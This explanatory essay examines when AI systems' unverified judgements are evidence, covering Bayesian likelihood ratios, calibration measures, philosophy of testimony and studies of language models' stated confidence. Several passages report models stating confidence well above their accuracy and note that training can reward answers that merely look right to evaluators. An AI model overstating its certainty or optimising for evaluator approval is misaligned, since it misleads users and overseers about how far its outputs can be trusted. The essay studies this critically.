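# When an AI system's unverified judgement counts as evidence

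## What makes an unverified judgement evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce many judgements. Examples are that a student's solution is correct, that an interest-rate cut has a 60% chance, that a program now works, or that a mathematical argument is sound. People act on many of these judgements before anyone has checked them, and often nobody ever does. The questions of when such a judgement gives a reasonable person grounds for belief, and how strong those grounds are, belong to statistics and to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Researchers in both fields worked out most of their answers for human witnesses, experts and measuring instruments.

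An unverified judgement is a claim by an AI system that nobody has yet compared with the facts or put through a reliable check. For example, a chatbot tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 23:40, and the traveller has not looked at the timetable. The timetable supplies the ground truth, which is the independently established answer to compare the judgement with. A claim is informal when it is made in ordinary language, so that no mechanical procedure can decide whether it follows from stated rules. A tenant's letter arguing that a broken boiler entitles her to end the lease early is informal, however good the argument. A formal check is a mechanical test that accepts or rejects a text written in a formal language, which is a language with exact rules. For example, an online shop's payment form rejects a card number if the last digit does not fit a sum over the other digits. This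 check almost never errs, but it tests only whether the digits fit the rule, not whether the account holds any money.

### How far a judgement should move a belief

A judgement supports a claim if the judgement is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. This is the same as the usual Bayesian definition, which Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, adopted for their experiments on language models: evidence confirms a hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis is more probable given the evidence than without it, disconfirms it when the hypothesis becomes less probable, and is irrelevant when nothing changes. Bayes' rule says how large the change should be. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

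odds after the judgement = odds before the judgement × likelihood ratio

With H for the claim and E for the judgement, the rule in full is

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = ( P(H) / P(not-H) ) × ( P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) )

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the judgement occurs when the claim is true than when it is false. The starting odds come from the base rate, which is the share of true claims among all claims of that kind.

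If an AI system that checks answers approves 90% of correct ones and 30% of wrong ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. When half of the answers are correct to begin with, approval raises the odds that an answer is correct from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. When only a tenth are correct, approval raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. In the second case, out of 1,000 answers, the system approves 90 of the 100 correct ones and 270 of the 900 wrong ones, so 270 of the 360 approved answers are wrong even though the system's error rates are the same as in the first case.

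Rejections from the same system are stronger evidence than its approvals. It rejects 10% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, a ratio of one to seven, so a rejection lowers the probability that an answer is correct from a prior of 50% to 12.5%. A single figure for a judge's accuracy doesn't show this difference.

Suppose a second system with the same two rates also approves the answer that now stands at 25%. If its mistakes are independent of the first system's, the odds triple again, from 1:3 to 3:3, and the probability rises to 50%. If it just repeats the first verdict, the probability stays at 25%. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved this in *Experts* (2001) for a novice who hears several specialists agree. The second approval multiplies the odds by the rate at which the second system approves right answers divided by the rate at which it approves wrong ones, counting only answers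 the first system has already approved. A blind follower approves all of these, so the ratio is 1. A follower that echoes the first system only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if it is equally likely to echo approvals of right and wrong answers. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

Most real cases probably lie in between. If the second system, looking only at answers the first has passed, approves 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, its approval adds a likelihood ratio of about 1.36 and raises the probability that the answer is right from 25% to 31%. Two good judges will often agree simply because both are right, so agreement alone is not a sign of copying. Their judgements need to be independent given the truth of the matter, and Goldman shows that partial independence is enough for some gain. He describes two ways in which a second judge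 can have it. She may reach her belief without relying on the first judge at all, as with separate eyewitnesses or separate experiments. Or she may start from the first judge's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and still end up agreeing.

This arithmetic depends on the 90% and the 30%, which somebody has to estimate from a reference class of past cases with known answers. A system may approve few wrong answers in school algebra but many in contract law, and a rate computed over both would then be too high for algebra and too low for contract law.

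### Measuring a judge's record

Many AI systems judge a claim by giving it a number instead of a yes or no. A system is well calibrated if its numbers match how often the claims are true, so that four in five of the claims it rates at 80% are true. It has good discrimination if it tends to score true claims higher than false ones. Researchers mostly use the same few quantities to measure how well current models do on each.

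Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes for each group the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages these differences with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × | accuracy in group − mean confidence in group |

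The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a judge gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) points out that the score therefore reflects discrimination as well as calibration. The usual measure of discrimination alone is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer received the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

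Three hypothetical judges estimate the probability that each of 200 answers is right, and 140 of the answers are right. The first judge gives 70% every time. The second gives 90% for 150 of the answers, of which 135 are right, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 are right. The third divides the answers into the same two groups but gives 99% for the first group and 60% for the second.

| Judge | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Likelihood ratio of the higher figure |
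|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "70%" | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "90%" or "10%" | 0 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 3.9 |
| "99%" or "60%" | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 3.9 |

The first judge has a perfect ECE because it always states the base rate. But it says "70%" about every answer, right or wrong, so its statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about any single item. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this case, and *CALIBER* (2026) also warns against reading ECE on its own. The third judge is the opposite case. Anyone who takes its "99%" at face value will be overconfident, since only nine in ten of those answers are right. Anyone who has its record can read "99%" as 90%, which makes its judgement exactly as informative as the second judge's. A judgement is therefore evidence to a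 hearer with the judge's record if it discriminates between right and wrong answers, while calibration matters to a hearer who has only the number.

The Brier score can also mislead when a judge grades its own answers, because a system that answers more questions correctly gets a better score without any change in how it assigns confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that a system that always states confidence q and has accuracy a gets a Brier score of q² + a(1 − 2q). A system that says "90%" about everything scores 0.33 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.17 if it is right 80% of the time. The second score is better than the constant judge's score in the table, but readers still can't use the stated 90% to work out which answers to doubt.

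### Why a good record can mislead

A record describes past cases, and the next case may differ from them. The most familiar difference is a new kind of question. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for accurate confidence, then compared its results on two sets of mathematics problems, one much harder than the other. On the harder set, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They attribute this to how such models distribute their confidence before the training starts. In three small models, fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below one half, whether the answers were right or wrong. Larger systems may behave better, but the same problem can affect any system. In the approval example, if the checker meets an unfamiliar kind of question and approves 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, its likelihood ratio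 falls to 1.5. Its approval then raises a 10% prior to 14%, not to the 25% calculated from the old record.

Juan Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer diagnoses and treatments. Watson had a good reputation in the United States, though some reports say it was exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched what local clinicians thought best. Disagreement with clinicians is weaker evidence of failure than patients' outcomes would be, but it suggests that a system can be reliable in one place only.

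Selecting the most confident outputs weakens the evidence in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the same checker examines ten candidate answers to one question, and the user sees only an answer that it approved. If all ten are wrong and the checker's errors on them are independent, it still approves at least one 97% of the time, because 1 − 0.7¹⁰ is 0.97. If exactly one of the ten is right, it approves at least one 99.6% of the time. Learning that the system found an approved answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02 on the question of whether a correct answer was among the ten, compared with 3 for a single approval taken alone.

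Graded confidence has a similar problem, because stated confidence contains error and the outputs with the highest stated confidence are disproportionately those where it was overstated. A judge with perfect calibration at every level would avoid this, since its 99% claims would be right 99% of the time, but a low ECE does not establish perfect calibration. If one answer in a hundred falls in the top group and confidence there exceeds accuracy by 30 percentage points, the gap adds only 0.003 to the ECE, yet a user who sees only the top group gets the full 30 points. Developers can also select at an earlier stage. Durán observes that they can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the input data and tuning the settings until the figure looks good.

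Agreement among judges with good individual records is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same items. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers adopt all his beliefs. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than one. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that, without evidence to the contrary, one may presume that experts' opinions are independent and count how many hold each view. Goldman rejects this presumption because people who work in the same field have usually learned from some of the same teachers and sources, even if they never influence one another directly, so dependence is the more likely default. His reply seems even stronger for AI systems, since two instances of one model share everything they learned, and different models may have learned from much the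 same text. How much their errors overlap is an empirical question.

The fourth weakness comes from training that rewards looking right. Goldman considers whether a novice can judge experts by how they argue, and accepts that a speaker who answers every objection probably knows more than one who answers none. He trusts quickness and smoothness much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without the knowledge. Following the legal scholar Scott Brewer, he argues that demeanour is a particularly bad guide when people can earn a lot by having a convincing one. Training can create the same problem in an AI system. If developers reward outputs that evaluators approve of, wrong answers as well as right ones will acquire the qualities that win approval. Suppose approval of correct answers rises from 90% to 95%, and approval of wrong ones from 30% to 80%. Evaluators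 now approve of more answers of both kinds, but the likelihood ratio has dropped from 3 to about 1.2. Users add to the problem by taking fluent and confident presentation as a sign of credibility even where it has no connection with accuracy, according to earlier research cited in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026).

Better rewards only partly help. The method Wang and colleagues examined gives a model a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty, the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome. During training, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not improve. The model had moved the few confidence values it used most closer to its average accuracy, much as the first judge in the table would, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

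None of this requires dishonesty. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The two groups may have studied different drugs, so the figures do not isolate the effect of funding, but they are reason enough for a reader to ask what a source stood to gain.

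### Testimony or instrument reading

The argument so far has assumed that somebody has a record. Often nobody does, or the person who needs it doesn't, and philosophers disagree about what a hearer may then believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the two main camps in the long-standing dispute over human speakers. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who look back to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it.

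One objection to reductionism is that it is circular. To learn whether people generally speak the truth, I would have to rely on Bill to confirm what Alice said, and on someone else to vouch for Bill. Nobody has time to personally check enough reports in history, medicine and physics. "Testimony in general" also mixes topics on which people are very reliable, such as their own taste in music, with topics on which they are not. Some reductionists therefore require only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. That version has trouble explaining how small children seem to learn from their parents long before they can assess them, or how a traveller can learn the way to a hotel from a stranger in a foreign city. Psychological evidence also suggests that people are poor at spotting false testimony.

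Critics object that non-reductionism permits gullibility, since it seems to allow believing an anonymous blogger. In another example, aliens drop a notebook containing an entry, in what looks like English, about tigers eating some of their friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt the entry or to believe it, and believing it would seem irrational to most people. Hybrid views try to combine parts of reductionism and non-reductionism, for example by exempting children from the need for reasons, or by accepting weaker reasons from the hearer if the speaker is in fact reliable.

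Whether these rules cover an AI system's output depends on why the presumption was supposed to hold. Reid based it on people's natural disposition to tell the truth, along with some sense of when to distrust others. The philosopher Tyler Burge bases it on two default entitlements, which *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) describes as relying on one's understanding of what the source presents as true and relying on the source's rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* counts him among the first defenders of a non-reductionist view, and he later extended his work to computer-aided cases. The first entitlement readily applies to a chatbot's sentence, but whether the second does is in question.

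*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat AI outputs as testimony in practice. It uses Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information. A thermometer is a mere source, so people check its calibration but not its honesty. With an informant, they ask about sincerity, raise challenges and accept retractions, and according to the paper they treat AI systems the same way. This is a fair description of many conversations with chatbots, but it does not show that the practice leads to true beliefs. For instance, a retraction is evidence of an earlier mistake only if the system withdraws wrong answers more readily than right ones when a user objects.

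*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) is more sceptical. It holds that a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony but lacks the standing of a testifier, because no speaker takes responsibility for its output. The human origin of the training text supports an output only to the extent that corrections aimed at the truth survived selection and training. On this view, the presumption in favour of human speakers does not extend to a model trained on their words.

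The alternative is to treat the output as an instrument reading, which needs a record. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds this unsatisfactory as well and goes through three accounts of how instruments give knowledge:

- Keith Lehrer requires the user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to defend this against objections. Freiman replies that it remains unclear how much of the inner workings the user must then understand.
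- Ernest Sosa lets trust grow by induction, as the instrument keeps delivering truths. Freiman asks how the user finds out that they were truths.
- Alan Millar appeals to a practised ability to recognise what an indicator indicates, as a driver does with a fuel gauge. The causal chain behind the gauge stays a black box.

Freiman's main complaint is that all such accounts examine the instrument and the user's perception of it, but not the content of its output. Testimony, meanwhile, presupposes a human speaker with a moral character. He proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs whose source is not human but whose content is still scrutinised. The proposal identifies the gap well, but a new category does not by itself establish when such a belief is justified. Comparing chatbots to gauges also raises a problem about reference classes. A fuel gauge measures only one quantity,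 while a chatbot can answer questions about fuel, tax law and the Hittites, and no single reliability figure covers all three.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the presumptive right lets a hearer assume a likelihood ratio above 1 without a track record. This is hardest to deny for a stranger in the street, about whom the hearer has no information. An AI system that answers millions of people can have a track record, so a hearer who neglects it has less excuse. But the record usually reaches the hearer as more testimony, from the developer or whoever ran the tests, so the reductionist is again relying on testimony to justify trusting testimony. Goldman offers a way out of this circle. Some claims that only an expert can assess today can be checked by anyone later. Predicting a solar eclipse over a given town on a given date takes astronomy, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens.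 A novice who notes such claims and checks them later can build a record that doesn't depend on anyone's word. This works for forecasts and for code that either runs or does not, but much less well for judgements about things that can never be observed directly.

### Whether reliability is enough

Reliabilists think the debate about speakers and gauges is largely irrelevant. In the simplest version of reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman put forward, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019) adapted this to computer simulations under the name of computational reliabilism, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. Nobody needs to know how the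 algorithm works. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that AI systems need no understanding or intentions to yield justified outputs, provided they reliably track the truth.

Durán treats reliability as a propensity, meaning what the algorithm would usually deliver over an appropriate range of cases, rather than as a track record. His indicators of reliability are the algorithm's technical performance (including error rates and validation against data), how well it fits established science and expert knowledge, and what happens when other researchers test, replicate and dispute its results.

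Durán's main example shows why he thinks the first of these is not enough. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which is evidence that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in believing its verdicts, because nothing known about crime connects it with the shape of a face. The statistics give further grounds for caution. Durán reads the 0.954 as success in about 95% of classifications, but an AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one criminal and one non-criminal face, that the network ranked correctly. Also, roughly two in five of the photographs showed people convicted of or wanted for crimes, far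 above the rate on any ordinary street. Even if the network's likelihood ratio stayed the same there, most of its accusations would be false.

Several objections remain. Durán concedes that he has no complete answer on which indicators count in each case, how much weight each deserves and what to do when they conflict. The table of judges also shows a weakness in his definition. An algorithm that calls every answer correct, in a setting where 90% of answers are correct, produces true outputs most of the time, but those outputs are not evidence of anything. Indicators of good scientific practice might expose such an algorithm, but the requirement that outputs be true most of the time does not. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) discuss teams in which a person and an AI system predict better together than either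 does alone. They note that such success can be measured only once the true answers are in, that little is known about whether it persists when the data or the system change, and that a good overall figure can hide failures in subgroups. They conclude that past success should count as one indicator of reliability among several.

Karnatak and colleagues require more of a source than reliability on average. Language models can do one task impressively and fail at a similar one, and the user may not notice where the failures begin. So the system must also have what they call epistemic humility, which means showing the user, when they are about to rely on an answer, whether it is well supported, uncertain or outside the system's competence. The idea comes from accounts of second-order competence, the ability to recognise the limits of one's own reliability. This requirement is separate from accuracy,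 so a system that overstates its certainty fails it even if the answer is right, while one that flags a fabricated answer as unverified meets it. They add that users must be able to inspect and contest the grounds of an output, and that the system must not discount the knowledge of the people it serves.

The obvious objection is that a thermometer has no awareness of its limits, yet its readings are excellent evidence within its range. Philosophers have a similar reason for not requiring believers to reflect on their grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that many hold that children and animals have warranted beliefs even though they cannot examine the grounds for them. Karnatak and colleagues could answer that a thermometer has its range printed on its casing and a chatbot does not. They admit, however, that their conditions are principles that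 nobody has yet turned into a validated measure.

Humility is easy to measure because a warning that an answer may be wrong is itself a judgement. If a system attaches a warning to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, a warning cuts the odds that an answer is correct to a third of what they were, and the absence of a warning doubles them. The general disclaimer that many chatbots print under every reply has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Karnatak and colleagues expressly refuse to count such disclaimers as humility.

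## Stated confidence on questions with known answers

Many AI systems can give a probability that an answer is right, not just warn that it may be wrong. Trivia, exam questions and school mathematics come with answer keys, so researchers can compare thousands of these probabilities with whether the answers were right.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can take the model's confidence directly from these probabilities. If a multiple-choice question ends in "Answer:" and the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.7, its confidence in option B is 70%. Researchers can also ask the model to state a probability along with its answer, which is called verbalised confidence. Or they can ask the model the same question several times, with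 some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the answers agree. If four out of five answers match, the confidence is 80%.

The claim that models can partly tell which of their answers are right goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Most of the models had been trained only to predict text, without the further training that makes a chatbot. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples from the same test, which showed the models what kind of question to expect. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

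For open-ended questions, the group had the model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true", called P(True). This worked better when the model first saw several of its other attempts. They also trained an extra output, called P(IK) for "I know", to predict whether the model would get a question right before it had written any answer. P(IK) seems to depend at least partly on the model itself, and not only on how easy a question is for everyone. When the group compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's.

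Later work mostly studies confidence that chatbots state as a number, partly because many companies do not release token probabilities and partly because newer models reason in writing before they answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that has just written "therefore the answer should be C" will give C a high token probability whether or not C is right. They could compare the two measures in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, where the stated numbers usually had a slightly lower calibration error. The difference was much larger on open-ended mathematics in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, where Miao and Ungar (2026) tested three small open models and found an expected calibration error of 0.68 to 0.75 for token probabilities and 0.15 to 0.36 for stated numbers.

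In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between samples. They put the same trivia questions to two recent models and kept 99 of the questions. They also asked each model, in a separate request, for the probability that its answer was true. This version of P(True) needs no access to token probabilities.

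| Source of the confidence | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Stated afterwards, P(True) | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

Agreement did worst at separating right answers from wrong ones because the samples repeated the same mistakes. All three extra samples matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Even if they had matched every correct answer too, unanimous agreement would have a likelihood ratio of no more than 9/4, or 2.25, for DeepSeek and 4 for Claude. With so few errors, these limits are rough and the study can't show which way of asking for a number is best.

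Automatic marking against an answer key can make a system look more overconfident than it is. When the researchers checked the apparent errors by hand, seven turned out to be correct answers that the marking had missed, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". If a system gives such an answer with 95% confidence, it is counted as a confident error.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a much better result for sampling, an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. However, this measure counts how many of the ten samples match the answer key, not how many match one another, so nobody could compute it for a question whose answer is unknown. The model got 85% of the questions used for calibration either right every time or wrong every time. Whether one attempt is correct is therefore an excellent predictor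 of whether the next will be, but this doesn't help a user tell a question the model always gets right from one it always gets wrong.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests of stated confidence, and published their plan before collecting the data. Eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, answered questions from six sets and gave a probability with each answer. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct.

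The nine-point gap depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o was 86% confident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and got 36% of them right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, it was 79% confident and got 93% right. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence on the easiest ones, a pattern that psychologists found in people decades ago and call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder, which leaves it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

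Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test that changes difficulty alone. In LifeEval, the model learns a person's sex and that the person has lived to at least a certain age. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The official life tables of the US Social Security Administration give the actual probability. For a person of sex s who has reached age a, a guess of k with a margin of r years is right with probability

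P = sum over ages i from k − r to k + r of S(i) × q(i)

Here q(i) is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age i dies at that age, and S(i) is the chance of surviving from age a to age i. The test can therefore compare each stated probability with a true probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. (This scoring rule was a change from the preregistered plan.)

With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The actual probability rose by 82 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 46. On a straight line through these two results, stated figures above about 66% were too low on average, and those below it were too high.

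Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150, even though the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. Each 10-point rise in difficulty added 1.7 points of overconfidence in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the chat models. In Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, it added 10 points, so the model's stated confidence did not change with difficulty.

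Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. A language model that checked the written reasoning found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of 751 responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose expected calibration error was also low, at 0.040. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

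Because of the hard-easy effect, a model's measured overconfidence depends on the questions used to test it. A tester can make the same model look overconfident by choosing harder questions, or underconfident by choosing easier ones. To correct a stated confidence of 80%, a user has to know roughly how hard the question is for that model, which is often what the user hoped to learn from the stated confidence.

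### Scores worse than guessing

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately difficult test, *Confidence Bench*. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that no model can have trained on them. A quarter are about spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. The others are precise calculations, questions about particular words in well-known books, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered everything three times.

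As a baseline, the researchers used someone who guesses among the four options and honestly says "25%" each time. A quarter of these guesses are right, with a squared error of (1 − 0.25)², and the rest are wrong, with a squared error of 0.25². The expected Brier score is

0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875

The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five of the fifteen scored worse than the guesser, even though all five gave better answers than a guesser would and were right more than half of the time. The guesser has an advantage under the Brier score because events with a probability of 25% are more predictable than events with a probability of 60%, so these scores don't show that the five models' confidence was useless. A fairer comparison for each model is a speaker who gives the same answers and always states the model's overall accuracy, like the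 judge who always said "70%" in the earlier example. If the model's accuracy is a, this speaker scores a(1 − a).

| System | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant speaker with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
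| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser but better than its own constant speaker, so its numbers carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's numbers did no better than repeating "69%" every time. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than its constant speaker, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. Nearly all of its stated figures were close to 25% or above 80%, and the answers it rated above 80% were often wrong.

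The human baseline is one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, which is too little to support a claim that models match people. The difference between 0.103 and 0.105 is also smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. Although this is only one person's result, the volunteer beat the constant speaker by the widest margin, so the best models matched the volunteer's score partly by answering more questions correctly.

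The kiosk questions didn't work quite as intended. The better models gave their confidence as 25%, as they should if they had no information, but they were right far more than a quarter of the time. Either they had some information or the wrong options were easier to rule out than the designers had meant.

### Models of autumn 2026

Few results have been published on the models in use in autumn 2026, and most come from small tests. In the trivia comparison by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence was well calibrated. The same researchers had DeepSeek write 100 short claims about famous people and state its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for claims that Wikipedia contradicted, but only five claims were contradicted.

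*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested systems that answer questions from evidence and found clear overconfidence. The stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence figures and was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In that harder condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers a confidence of 90% or more and five a confidence between 60% and 89%. By simple arithmetic, 96 of the 118 were right, as was one of the five. A figure of 90% or more has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, because 22 of the 26 wrong answers also had one. A lower figure was a strong sign of error, but the model rarely gave one.

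In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of advanced mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. Eighty-seven of the problems turned out to be clearly stated and still open. The model had given itself an average probability of 61.7% of solving these, and it solved nine (10.3%).

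The hard-easy effect would predict this for extremely hard questions. The selection effect described earlier made the overconfidence worse, because the model chose problems it rated as solvable. The probabilities still had some value as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70, so a probability that high had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But five of the nine solutions came from two lines of argument that each settled several related problems, so the evidence for the ranking is weaker than nine independent successes would provide.

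### Why the stated number goes wrong

Preference training may be one cause of overconfidence. In this training, people compare a chatbot's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer, and people may prefer an assured tone. Michael and colleagues suggest this cause but did not test it. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that token probabilities looked miscalibrated after preference training. Temperature scaling fixed most of the problem on several tests. It divides the model's internal scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. Preference training had evidently exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them.

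Developers also train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so the reward doesn't push that confidence towards accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B this way. Its accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 59% to 64%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.32. On general questions outside mathematics, its ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

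Miao and Ungar looked for a more direct explanation in the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes a question. The researchers fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these activations, to predict how often the model would get the question right in 50 attempts. In one of the models, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. The two probes would have had similar weights if they had relied on the same information in the same way, but the cosine between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04.

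The researchers call this mismatch the confidence-faithfulness gap, and conclude that the model has usable information about its accuracy but does not use it when it generates a confidence score. Cacioli found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. Probes of its activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.84, compared with 0.55 for its stated confidence, which is barely better than chance.

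The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they may appear, because activations are correlated with one another and two probes with very different weights can still give similar readings. Miao and Ungar also report that the relation between confidence and accuracy reversed when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, which they attribute to interference from the reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took their measurements before the model had written anything, so the worked solution can't be the cause. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to large systems, since Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.94, leaves much less room for hidden information than Gemma's 0.55.

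### Remedies and new kinds of question

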